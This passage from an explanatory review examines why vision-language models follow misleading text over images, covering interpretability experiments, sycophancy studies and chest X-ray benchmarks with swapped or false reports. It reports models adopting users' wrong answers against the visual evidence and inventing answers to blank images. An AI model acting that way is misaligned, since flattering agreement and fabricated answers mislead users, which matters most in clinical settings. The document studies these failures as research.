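These models had counted the objects correctly moments earlier, and usually did so again once a few attention heads were turned off, so in most cases they had got enough from the image to answer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, make the same argument about a different conflict. They showed ten models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, pictures of oddly coloured objects, such as a blue banana. Nothing in the prompt called the banana yellow, so the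 competing answer came from what the model had learned in training. The models favoured the colour in the picture in 58 to 96 percent of cases.

To find out what had gone wrong in the rest, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the object's colour from the model's internal vectors. The probe scored above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network and above 0.99 by the middle, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow", so information about the colour had evidently reached the language model in both cases.

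A probe can pick up information that the model itself never uses, as Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, point out. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore also changed the vectors to see whether the answer would change, a method known as activation patching:

1. They gave the model a picture of a yellow banana and saved its vectors at one layer.
2. They gave it the blue banana, stopped at the same layer and replaced the vectors with the saved ones.
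3. They let the remaining layers finish and compared the new answer with the original.

Patching nine models changed 60 to 84 percent of their answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. Replacing only the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2 percent of answers. The vectors at the image tokens therefore influence the answer.

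However, that result covers cases in which the model had answered "blue", and it does not explain the failures. The saved vectors came from a yellow banana, so after the swap both the image and the model's prior knowledge favoured "yellow". It is therefore unsurprising that none of the 900 patched answers changed in the other direction. The researchers also report that the gap between the two colours' final scores predicts how often a model succeeds, with a correlation of 0.85 across seven models. But they defined success by which of those scores was higher, so the correlation adds little information.

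A better test of the failures is to strengthen the image's influence and see whether the answers improve. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried this in two ways on three models. First, they added the average difference between a model's vectors for recoloured and normal pictures to every token, which raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points at the best layer. Second, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits the vectors into separate features, to strengthen the features linked to the recoloured pictures and weaken those linked to the normal ones, which raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points. The largest gain was in InternVL2, which rose from 83.6 to 87.4 percent and made about a quarter fewer errors. In that model, both methods worked best in an early layer and did almost nothing at the layer where the score for the picture's colour normally overtook the competing score.

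Vankadaru and DuTell, whose pictures also contradict a model's expectations, found the same imbalance between weakening the image's influence and strengthening it. They identified the 20 heads in each model that contributed most to the answer the image supports. Switching off these heads reversed 4 to 25 percent of the correct answers in seven of eight architectures. Tripling their effect recovered only 12 to 33 percent of the cases in which the model had ignored the picture. Sharpening the unexpected object in a clear picture did not help. When the whole picture was heavily blurred, restoring only that object raised the share of correct answers by 10 to 35 percentage points, so poor visibility explains some failures but not those on clear pictures.

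Why the model gives the wrong count probably depends on the number of objects. When it is nearly certain that the image shows three waterlilies but still describes four, the prompt overrode a count the model had correctly taken from the image. With nine cats, the model was much less certain of the count from the image, so the prompt had less to override.

Models can also follow the image when they should not. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. Accuracy was 18 to 56 percent, because the models often reported the colour in the picture. When a model answered "red", the answer depended on 2.5 to 4.8 percent of its attention heads. Switching those heads off changed 68 to 96 percent of such answers to the colour in the picture, but affected at most 7.5 percent of answers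 to questions about the picture itself. These heads were mostly in the second half of the network, whereas many of the heads that copied false counts were in the first layer or two. A claim in the prompt and a fact learned in training may therefore compete with the image in different parts of the model.

### Router heads

Hua and colleagues paired captions with photographs, which allows a cleaner test because the prompt told the model which of the two to report. The models' internal vectors contained both answers and information about whether they agreed. By the final layers, a probe could tell matching pairs from mismatched ones almost perfectly. The models still made errors, so the researchers looked at how the vectors were organised.

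They sorted the vectors into groups by similarity and checked whether the groups matched the images or the captions more closely. On the Pascal VOC dataset, where Qwen2.5-VL did well, the groups matched whichever source the prompt had asked about. On the tiny images of CIFAR-100, where the model did badly at reporting the image, the groups matched the captions even when the prompt had asked about the image. Across models and datasets, how strongly the groups favoured the requested source correlated with accuracy at 0.94.

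Hua and colleagues looked for the components responsible by multiplying the output of one head at a time by a factor between −10 and 10. They did this only at the last token of the prompt, from which the model begins its answer. Some heads favoured the image or the caption regardless of the instruction. Others, which the researchers call router heads, favoured whichever source the prompt specified. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after the output of one head of each kind was multiplied by ten.

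| Head strengthened | Reporting the image, Pascal VOC | Reporting the image, CIFAR-10 | Reporting the caption, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 34.5% | 86.0% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 44.5% | 92.3% |
| Image head | 96.3% | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Caption head | 73.5% | 24.8% | 96.3% |

Strengthening the image head raised accuracy on pictures but lowered it on captions, and strengthening the caption head did the opposite. Only the router head improved both, although on a fifth dataset, of bird colours, it lowered caption accuracy by about five points. Part of the text-following in this experiment was therefore a failure to select the source the user had asked for. There must have been other causes too, since the model still got more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong with the router head strengthened. Multiplying a head's output by ten also takes it far outside its normal range,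 so the experiment is better evidence of what the head can do than of how much it normally contributes.

### Attention to text and to images

Attention weights look like an easier way to find out which source a model relies on, because researchers can read them without altering anything. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, use them to calculate a modality dominance index, which compares the average attention on a text token with the average on a token from another modality, such as an image:

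index = (AT / nT) / (AO / nO)

AT and AO are the total attention the model gives to the text and to the other input while writing its answer, and nT and nO are the numbers of tokens in the two inputs. An index of 1 means equal attention per token. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about images from a range of academic subjects, the index rose from 2.26 in the first two layers to 33.10 in the last two.

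The image tokens together still received 54.4 percent of the attention in those last layers, so an index of 33 does not mean the model had almost stopped using the image. An average example had about 119 text tokens and 3,584 image tokens, so each text token received about 0.38 percent of the attention and each image token about 0.015 percent, a ratio of 25. The published figure is higher because Wu and colleagues calculated attention per token within each example before averaging.

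The index therefore depends heavily on how many tokens the software uses for an image. Wu and colleagues showed this with an audio model by repeating the sound tokens ten times, which added no information but raised the index in the last layers from 1.16 to 8.70. They also removed 90 percent of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping those that the image encoder had given the most attention. The index fell from 15.63 to 3.46, but accuracy stayed about the same, going from 33.2 to 33.7 percent. When they removed the same number at random, the index was 3.49 and accuracy fell to 30.3 percent. The choice of which tokens to keep therefore affected accuracy but barely changed the index.

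A source's share of attention, even if measured perfectly, would not show how much that source influenced the answer. An attention head multiplies each token's weight by the content it takes from that token, and the content may matter more than the weight. Suppose a head gives 90 percent of its attention to a text token whose content would raise the score for "yes" by 0.1, and 10 percent to an image token whose content would lower it by 5. The text raises the score by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the image lowers it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is more than five times the effect with a ninth of the attention.

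Text tokens can also carry information from the image, because earlier layers have already mixed the two. Vankadaru and DuTell found that the share of the image's effect that passed through the question's tokens ranged from almost none in one model to more than half in Gemma-3-12B. When a late layer attends to text, it may therefore be using information that came from the image. In Janus-Pro, the head that did most to spread false counts gave nearly all its attention to image tokens, so anyone judging by attention alone would have mistaken it for a head that helps the model use the image.

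Wu and colleagues say that the index is not a causal measure, but they argue that models neglect images when they need them most. They sorted questions by index and then removed the images. Accuracy fell from 30 to 10 percent in the group with the highest index and rose from 15 to 20 percent in the group with the lowest. The accuracies move in steps of five points, which suggests that the groups were small. If the pattern is real, it could equally mean that the image had the most influence on questions where each image token received relatively little attention.

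### Explanations from training

Researchers have proposed three ways that training could lead models to follow text over images, and the evidence for each is incomplete. Deng and colleagues proposed the most common explanation, that models train on more pure text than paired images and text, and Wu and colleagues repeat it as a likely cause. The copying heads that LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share fit this explanation, since the heads probably formed during training on text alone.

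*Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) has more direct evidence, from the training stage in which a model learns to answer questions about images. It compares how much the model improved on the target responses when given both image and text with how much it improved when given only the text. The two gains were nearly identical throughout, so the model got better at producing the responses without making more use of the image. Some of that improvement may be harmless, because a model has to learn the usual form of an answer whatever the picture shows.

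These studies do not isolate the effect of the amount of training text, because they did not train otherwise identical models on different proportions of text and images. The explanation also has to account for the models that favour images. Two of the four models that Barua and colleagues measured gave images more weight than text, although their language models presumably also learned mostly from text.

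A second possible cause is data that a model can answer correctly without using the visuals. *Intent detection* means working out what a speaker wants from video, sound and words. *Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a text-only language model beat most multimodal models on two standard datasets for this task, by about 9 and 4 percent. More than 90 percent of the examples needed the text for a correct answer. Removing the biased examples eliminated over half of one dataset and over 70 percent of the other.

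Hong and Quan replaced the images in 1,000 ordinary test questions with black rectangles and gave the questions to nine models. In 18.6 percent of cases, the probabilities behind the model's answer barely changed, even though there were signs that the model had registered the blank image. In another 28.1 percent, the probabilities did change, but the model still invented an answer. Results varied widely by model. Pixtral-12B answered 72 percent of the questions, while the Qwen3-VL models declined to answer 93 to 98 percent. Within a generation, larger models were no safer. The share of cases in which the probabilities changed but the model still invented an answer rose from 25.5 percent in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1 percent in the 72-billion-parameter version.

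These experiments show that some datasets reward a model for reading the text and ignoring the rest. It is still conjecture that such datasets taught models to follow the text, because none of these experiments compared models trained with and without them. The improvement in Qwen3-VL suggests that developers can change how a model responds to a missing image. Hong and Quan attribute that improvement to training after the main stage.

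The third explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user against the evidence. *PENDULUM* (2025), a test for this tendency, classes siding with a user's suggestion over the picture as sycophancy. It has an example much like the waterlilies, in which two models correctly count three soccer players when asked plainly. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their responses, and if people prefer responses that agree with them, the model may learn to agree.

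Newer models do adopt wrong answers that users suggest. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude-Sonnet-4.6, on clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs of people. They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly, then asked them again with a wrong answer added to the prompt. When the prompt stated the wrong answer as a fact, the models adopted it in 58 percent of cases on average, ranging from 31 percent for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 79 percent for GPT-5.4-Mini. The rate was 45 percent when the prompt appealed to authority and 40 percent when it appealed to what other people think. Expressions of strong personal conviction were the least effective in every model but one.

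The flat statement worked best, which counts slightly against the idea that the models were trying to please the user. A user who insists on an answer has more reason to be displeased by a different one than a user who mentions it in passing. The models may have treated the statement as information, much as they treat a caption or a false count, or they may have learned to resist obvious pressure. In another experiment with the mathematical figures, Islam and colleagues gave the models back their own reasoning from before the user introduced the wrong answer, and 79.2 percent of the sycophantic answers became correct. The user's claim had changed the reasoning as well as the final answer, even though the picture was the same.

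Islam and colleagues cite earlier work for the link to training on human ratings and do not test it. *Language Bias in LVLMs* comes closest to testing it. That study also followed models through preference tuning, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. For the better responses, the gain from text alone was larger than the gain from text and image together, so this kind of training can increase reliance on text. But the problem is unlikely to begin there. Vankadaru and DuTell tested MiMo-VL-7B before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its responses, and at both stages a strong expectation made it less likely to report what the picture showed. Their pictures contradicted the model's own expectations and involved no user with an opinion, so the result does not rule out a separate effect of training on agreement with users.

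## Chest X-rays paired with misleading notes and reports

Medical text is usually true, and the person who wrote it has often examined the patient or the scan. A model that relies on it will usually be right, so text-following is harder to judge here than with a false caption or an invented waterlily. The experiments below use text that belongs to another patient or is deliberately wrong.

### Swapping text between patients

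*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and the reports radiologists wrote about them. Half the cases were labeled "No Finding", and the rest had exactly one of five conditions: fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid in the lung itself (edema), or consolidation, in which something other than air fills part of the lung. The models had to answer yes or no to whether a case was abnormal.

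Each model answered with the matching image and text, with only one of the two, and with one of them replaced by that of a patient with the opposite label. An X-ray of healthy lungs might therefore come with text about a pleural effusion. These are the accuracies of four of the models:

| Model | Matching image and text | Text alone | Image alone | Wrong text | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
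| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 67% | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 68% | 17% | 82% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 78% | 50% | 20% | 78% |

The last two columns show the same result scored in two ways, although Restrepo and colleagues contrast them, saying that the wrong text sharply lowers a model's accuracy while the wrong image barely affects it. After either swap, the image supports one answer and the text supports the other. The researchers counted the image's answer as correct when they replaced the text, and the text's answer as correct when they replaced the image. GPT-5's 18 percent accuracy with the wrong text is therefore how often it followed the image, and its 82 percent accuracy with the wrong image is how often it followed the text. With only two possible answers, the figures should add up to about 100, and they do for all four models.

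Comparing the wrong-image column with the matching one is more informative, because both count the text's answer as correct. GPT-5 gave that answer in 83 percent of cases when the X-ray agreed with the text and in 82 percent when it didn't, so the X-ray hardly affected its answers. The X-ray had slightly more effect on Google's medical models. When it contradicted the text, the share of cases in which MedGemma gave the text's answer fell from 76 to 72 percent, and MedGemma 1.5's share fell from 79 to 74.

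Restrepo and colleagues also calculated a negative flip rate, which they define as the share of correct answers that became wrong after a swap. They report 62 percent for GPT-5 with the wrong text, but the rate should be at least 78 percent by their definition, because accuracy fell from 83 to 18 percent and so at least 65 of every 83 correct answers became wrong. The published rates are closer to shares of all cases, which is how the team calculated them in an earlier paper.

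Janus-Pro had the lowest published rate, 31 percent, but not because it used the X-rays well. When the researchers asked it the same question in four different wordings, its answers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

### Where the text and the labels came from

How bad these results are depends on what the text contained, which Restrepo and colleagues describe inconsistently. In one place they call it a report of "radiological findings and clinical interpretation", and in another the indication or history, which the referrer writes before anyone has seen the X-ray. It was probably the report, because the same kind of swap was used a year earlier with radiology reports. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) introduced the swaps, tested them on six open models, and states that the text for the chest X-rays was the radiology reports.

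The labels came from the same reports. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) explains that two programs searched each report's impression, the section with the radiologist's conclusions, for mentions of each condition and judged whether each mention was positive, negative or uncertain. If there was no impression, they searched the findings section. A model given the full report therefore had the sentences that determined the label. Its 83 percent from text alone measures how well it understood a radiologist's conclusions, and is little evidence of whether it could diagnose a patient from the history.

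With text this informative, following it is a good policy. Suppose a model knows only that its reading of the text is right in 83 percent of cases and its reading of the image in 67 percent, and that the two kinds of error are independent. When the readings disagree, the odds that the text is right are

(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.17 × 0.67) ≈ 2.4,

or about 71 percent. The best this model can do is give the text's answer every time, which would earn it 83 percent with both sources. That is what GPT-5 scored. For Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5 the choice is even simpler, because a score of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question means that they got nothing useful from the image.

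The calculation treats every X-ray as equally clear, though. A model that used both sources well would sometimes favor the image over the text, such as when a large effusion is obvious and the report is vague. Changing the X-ray had only a one-point effect, which suggests that GPT-5 almost never did this. A model that gives nearly the same answers whichever X-ray it receives cannot detect that someone has attached a report to the wrong patient.

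The negative flip rate has a related weakness. It starts from answers that were correct when the model had the matching image and text, and many of those were probably correct only because of the text. In those cases, replacing the text removes the basis for the correct answer rather than overriding something the model had detected in the X-ray.

Errors in the labels complicate the scores from images, because a model that reads a mislabeled X-ray correctly is marked wrong. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts reviewed 120 MIMIC-CXR images. One disagreed with the label in 58 cases and the other in 49. At least one expert disagreed in 71 cases, and the original report supported the expert in 61 of those. The programs that extracted the labels from the reports had often misread them, especially where a report ruled a condition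 out.

The error rate is probably lower among cases with a single clear label, like those that Restrepo and colleagues used. In the MC-CXR benchmark, described below, a radiologist checked 240 such cases and changed 26 labels, or 11 percent. Wrong labels also penalise a model that reads the report correctly, so they might partly explain why neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro scored above 83 percent from the text. They are unlikely to explain most of the gap between text and image scores.

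In the 2025 experiments, the models also had to classify retinal scans as showing glaucoma or not. The scans came with clinical notes and basic patient data. The models again relied heavily on the text, though Med-LLaVA, one of the two medical models, relied on it less than the others.

The same paper reports that text swaps made the models overconfident. In some models the relationship between confidence and accuracy reversed, so the answers with the highest probability were the most likely to be wrong. The swaps would produce this pattern in any model that relies on text, because a clearer report makes the model more confident and, after a swap, leads it more reliably to the answer that the researchers count as wrong.

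### Old and unrelated reports

If models relied on any text they received, an old report about another part of the body should mislead them too. Restrepo and colleagues tested this in 2026. For each case, GPT-5 wrote five fictional reports dated 3 to 12 months before the current chest X-ray: a brain MRI, a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis, an ultrasound of the wrist, an X-ray of the knee, and an earlier chest X-ray. All five were normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and described abnormalities if it was normal. The models received up to five of these reports, followed by the current X-ray and its own text.

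The commercial models largely resisted. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86 percent without the old reports to 84 percent with all five, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 86 to 85. Some smaller models did much worse:

| Model | No earlier reports | With earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 84% |
| MedGemma | 84% | 80% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 85% | 71% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79% | 66% |
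| Janus-Pro | 70% | as low as 53% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro nearly always followed the one current text pointing to the right answer, even when they also received up to five reports pointing to the wrong one, so they evidently used the date or subject of a report. This doesn't fit Restrepo and colleagues' conclusion that models "treat all provided text as equally informative", though the conclusion describes Janus-Pro reasonably well. MedGemma 1.5 had a large drop while the original MedGemma lost only four points, so a newer medical model isn't necessarily harder to distract.

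The models could resist these reports without using the X-ray. The current text was still there and correct, so a model could score well by choosing the right document. The test also mixes two problems, because a contradictory chest X-ray from a few months earlier is relevant, unlike a wrist ultrasound. A radiologist would want to know about the earlier X-ray and would then have to decide whether the patient's condition had changed.

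### Starting from the image

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, first tested each model on the X-ray alone. For each of the benchmark's 240 MIMIC-CXR cases, a radiologist confirmed what the image showed, rather than relying on the label extracted from the report, and chose a plausible wrong label that the patient's report did not support. The models answered with a single letter, choosing from twelve labels such as pneumonia, fracture or "No Finding".

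The researchers then added one piece of context at a time. The text context was the indication, the report on an earlier X-ray, or a preliminary note about the current one. The visual context was an earlier X-ray or an arrow drawn on the current one. Each kind had a reliable and a misleading version. To make misleading text, the radiologist rewrote the original to suggest the wrong label, keeping details such as location and severity where possible. The misleading earlier X-ray came from another patient who had the suggested condition, and the misleading arrow pointed away from the abnormality.

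Their main measure is the switch-to-wrong rate:

switch-to-wrong rate = (cases right from the image alone and wrong with the context) / (cases right from the image alone)

If a model correctly identifies 50 X-rays without any context and gets 20 of them wrong when a misleading indication is added, its rate is 40 percent. The measure excludes X-rays that the model got wrong from the image alone, because the text did not cause those errors. The results below are averages over ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last column gives the share of switches under misleading context that ended on the label the context was meant to suggest.

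| Context | Switch-to-wrong rate, reliable version | Switch-to-wrong rate, misleading version | Switches to the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Models changed 45.6 percent of their correct answers when given a misleading indication and 31.3 percent when given the genuine one. Some of this switching is instability that almost any addition to the prompt could trigger. The genuine texts were imperfect controls, because a genuine indication or earlier report may not point to the current finding. The comparison is cleaner for preliminary notes, because the reliable note came from the report on the same X-ray. Models changed 13.3 percent of their correct answers with the reliable note and 78.1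 percent with the misleading one, a difference far too large to be instability.

The models followed the preliminary note most, the earlier report less and the indication least. This order is sensible because a preliminary note describes the current X-ray, while an earlier report describes a scan that may be out of date and an indication often records only what the referrer suspects. Lee and colleagues did not vary these properties separately, so the models may have responded to something else, such as how directly each conclusion was worded.

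### Lucky guesses

Some of the models' correct answers may be guesses. Random choice among the twelve labels would be right 8.3 percent of the time, and the ten models were right only 8.3 to 35.8 percent of the time from the image alone. Llama-3.2-11B scored lowest, with 20 of 240 correct, exactly the number expected from guessing. Its switches can't show that text overrode information from the image, because there is no sign that it got any. A model that picked a new letter at random each time would have a switch-to-wrong rate of 92 percent even if the text had no influence on it.

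Lucky guesses are a smaller problem for the better models. GPT-5.5 identified 73 of the 240 X-rays correctly. If it recognised some of them and guessed evenly among the twelve labels for the rest, it recognised about 58 and guessed the other 15 correctly. In a later run on those 73 cases, a misleading note led it to the wrong answer in 56. Even if those 56 included all 15 lucky guesses, the note would still have overturned about 41 of the 58 answers that came from the image, or 71 percent. These figures are rough because real guesses are not spread evenly, but lucky guesses would have to be much more common to account for the result.

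The same calculation is less conclusive for the misleading earlier report, which led GPT-5.5 to the wrong answer in 40 of the 73 cases. Removing 15 lucky guesses from both counts leaves 25 of 58, or 43 percent. That is still substantial, but not much higher than the rates at which genuine context disrupted the average model's answers.

### Where the switches ended

Which label the models switched to is stronger evidence of the text's influence than how often they switched. An answer with little support from the image can easily change when the prompt changes, but it would not be especially likely to change to the label that a radiologist wrote into the note. A wrong answer picked at random from the other eleven labels would match the suggested one 9 percent of the time. Across all ten models, 713 of the 956 switches under misleading text (74.6 percent) were to the suggested label, compared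 with 78 of 443 (17.6 percent) under misleading visual context.

Nine percent may be too low a baseline, because the radiologist chose plausible wrong labels and a model might favour those anyway. The visual results are a stricter baseline. Each case had the same suggested label whether the misleading context was text or visual, so plausibility alone should have drawn models to that label in both. The text result is still more than four times as high as the visual one. It also doesn't depend on the unusually persuasive notes, since without them 65.3 percent of the text switches ended on the suggested label.

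This shows that many of the new answers came from the text, but not that the models gave up correct readings of the image. A model that had only guessed "edema" could also reasonably switch to pneumonia after receiving a note about it. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding models that scored below 20 percent from the image alone. The gap between text and visual context was 55.9 points among the remaining models and 57.0 points among all ten, so the weakest models did not cause it, although the remaining models must still have made some lucky guesses.

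The text was almost certainly stronger evidence than the visual context, as it was for the four models that Barua and colleagues measured, so the gap between the two does not measure modality weight. The models in MC-CXR identified the right label in only about a quarter of X-rays, so an earlier X-ray probably gave them little information, and an arrow marks a place without naming a condition. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the models could recognise the suggested condition from the visual context alone.

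The two models trained for medical images, MedGemma 1.5 and NVIDIA's NV-Reason-CXR-3B, fit this account fairly well. Misleading notes lowered their average accuracy from 33.8 to 16.3 percent. Lee and colleagues point out that this fall was larger in percentage points than in the other groups, and conclude that specialisation does not protect a model. But the medical models started higher and kept about half of their accuracy, while the commercial models kept 41 percent and the general open models 31 percent. Most of the advantage came from NV-Reason-CXR-3B, which was also the best of the ten at identifying X-rays without help.

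### What reliable text added

The switch-to-wrong rate covers only cases the model initially answered correctly, so it can only record losses. If a genuine report led a model to correct twenty wrong answers but change five right answers to wrong ones, the rate would count only those five. Judging whether reliable context helps requires measuring accuracy over all 240 cases.

Average accuracy rose from 24 percent with the image alone to 30 percent with the genuine indication and 33 percent with the genuine earlier report. It reached 66 percent with the reliable preliminary note, though mostly because the models could copy a finding from text that contained it. But MedGemma 1.5 fell from 31.7 to 29.6 percent with the genuine indication, and InternVL3-8B fell by about half a percentage point.

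Adding the patient's own earlier X-ray did not help in the same way. Average accuracy with it was 23 percent, about a point lower than without it, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 21.2 to 14.2 percent. Radiologists compare the two images to see what has changed, but these models seem to have got little from the comparison.

The indication results are another reason to think that Restrepo and colleagues gave the models full reports, not just indications, in the swaps between patients. In MC-CXR, real indications added only about six points on average, whereas a note taken from the current report added more than forty. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because choosing among twelve labels is harder than answering yes or no. Still, it would be surprising if GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 83 percent with indications alone.

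These gains and the damage from misleading notes present developers with a trade-off. GPT-5.5's score rose from 30.4 to 70.8 percent with the correct note and fell to 10.8 percent with the misleading one. Making the model ignore notes would prevent the fall but lose the gain. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often notes are wrong in practice, which MC-CXR can't show because its researchers chose how many notes would be misleading.

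### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

Telling a model to prioritize the image made little difference in either X-ray experiment. When Restrepo and colleagues added this instruction, their results barely changed. Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that the current image was the primary evidence, but misleading notes still made it switch its answer in 75 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent under the ordinary prompt.

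A more specific instruction worked better. When the prompt told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image if the context disagreed with it, misleading notes caused 30 switches in 73 cases instead of 56, and misleading earlier reports caused 27 instead of 40. With the less specific instruction, the model may have accepted that the image came first without checking whether the text contradicted it. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with correct notes, so they do not know how much the more specific instruction would reduce the benefit of reliable text. Deng and colleagues found that fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B on misleading passages reduced that benefit slightly.

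Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, tested whether a model makes fewer of these mistakes if it describes the image before answering. They used FundusExpert-1B, a small model for photographs of the retina. It had to classify 100 photographs, half showing a hemorrhage (bleeding) and half showing drusen (yellow deposits). Commercial software outlined the abnormality, and the misleading text was a one-sentence claim that the findings suggested the other condition.

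| Input | Hemorrhages identified | Drusen identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 34% | 82% | 58% |
| Photograph with outline | 56% | 94% | 75% |
| Outline and correct claim | 72% | 98% | 85% |
| Outline and false claim | 26% | 66% | 46% |
| Outline, false claim and step-by-step description | 8% | 64% | 36% |

Step-by-step description made the model less accurate, almost entirely on hemorrhages, where its correct answers fell from 13 to 4. Park and Park suggest that the false claim shaped the model's description. This would resemble Islam and colleagues' finding that users' wrong answers altered a model's reasoning about a picture. But Park and Park did not test step-by-step description with the outline alone or with a correct claim. The instruction may simply have made this small model worse at the task, or pushed it further towards answering "drusen", which it already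 did too often without any text.

The false claim may also have had less effect on hemorrhages than it appears, because the model already called 66 percent of them drusen without an outline or a claim. The results for drusen are easier to interpret, because the model usually identified them correctly from the photograph. With the outline, it identified 47 of 50 correctly, and the false claim reduced that to 33.

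Text affected the model's answers even when it made no claim about the patient. In a separate test without outlines, Park and Park added a general description of one condition to the prompt. With a sentence on what hemorrhages look like, the model identified 72 percent of drusen, down from 82 percent, and with a sentence on drusen, it identified 22 percent of hemorrhages, down from 34 percent. Neither sentence gave evidence of which condition the photograph showed, so trust in a clinician's judgement cannot explain this effect.

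FundusExpert-1B has only about a billion parameters, so its failure is weak evidence about models trained extensively to reason. The X-ray experiments don't provide stronger evidence, because Lee and colleagues set the commercial models to minimal reasoning and limited the open models' answers to little more than a single letter. Longer reasoning might have raised or lowered their switch rates.

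## Radiologists reading with and without the clinical history

Lee and colleagues tested each model on an X-ray alone and then again with text. Researchers have run much the same experiment on radiologists since at least 1963, though usually with a genuine history. In a typical study, a group of radiologists interprets the same images twice, once with the history and once with nothing or only the patient's age and sex. The readings are weeks or months apart so that the radiologists have time to forget their first answers.

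Castillo and colleagues based their conclusion that clinical information improves accuracy on 16 of the 20 studies in their review, but the effect varies a good deal from study to study. Five of the studies they cover found the following:

| Images | Information added | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 X-rays of injured limbs | Exact site of the symptoms | 72% correct | 80% correct |
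| 226 foot X-rays | Drawing that marks the site of pain | 67% of fractures found | 73% of fractures found |
| 109 X-rays of various kinds | Request and patient's chart | Area of 0.75 | Area of 0.84 |
| 247 chest X-rays | Clinical history | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 45 CT scans of the head | Side of the body affected by a stroke | No significant difference | No significant difference |

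The "area" is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It equals the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect performance.

The stroke result is a little surprising, because a reader who knows which side of the body is weak knows which half of the brain to check. But the readers already knew the scans came from stroke patients. They also reread them after only 30 minutes, so they may have remembered their first answers.

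The evidence behind the review is fairly weak. Castillo and colleagues scored each study on a nine-point quality checklist, and the median score was 4. Only one study had a control group. In the text of the review, they also list Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993), *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, among the studies that found an improvement, but their table shows more false positives and a slight fall in overall performance.

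Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, accepted only studies in which the same readers interpreted the same tests twice, with and without the clinical information, under otherwise identical conditions. Across 16 articles, clinical information improved accuracy overall and never reduced it significantly. In a later review by Yapp and colleagues, most studies found that the history improved every measure of performance, and only one found a decline.

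The gain was smaller in the ten articles that used real clinical information than in the six whose researchers wrote plausible histories. This would make sense if invented histories are more relevant than real requests, which often contain very little information.

The value of the history also seems to depend on how much the image shows. In a 2002 study that Castillo and colleagues summarise, Mullins and colleagues compared stroke patients whose imaging requests contained the relevant clinical information with others whose requests did not. On CT, which often shows little in the first hours of a stroke, radiologists detected 52 percent of strokes with the information and 38 percent without it. On MRI, they detected 95 percent with it and 94 percent without it. This fits the cue-combination rule, under which text should change fewer answers when the image is strong evidence. However, the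 two groups contained different patients, and doctors may have been more likely to mention stroke when it was severe. Detection on MRI was also so high without the information that it could hardly have improved.

### Finding what the history suggests

Doubilet and Herman (1981) found a much larger effect than any in the table, using seven chest X-rays with a total of eight subtle abnormalities. According to Castillo and colleagues, readers detected 38 percent of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84 percent when it suggested the abnormality. Readers also reported nine abnormalities that did not exist, all suggested by the history.

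The 46-point gain compares a helpful history with an unrelated one. The unrelated history may have drawn attention away from the abnormality, so the gain might have been smaller in a comparison with no history. The false positives are stronger evidence that the history influenced the readings, because all of them were related to it, and at least a few should not have been if they were ordinary mistakes.

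Berbaum and colleagues reported a more reassuring result in *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs* (1986). They gave six readers a tentative diagnosis with each chest X-ray. Correct diagnoses improved detection, while plausible but incorrect ones led to very few false positives. Castillo and colleagues excluded this study from their synthesis because they considered its measurements unreliable and its account of cause and effect unclear. The two results may also be closer than they look, because the nine false positives are a count rather than a rate.

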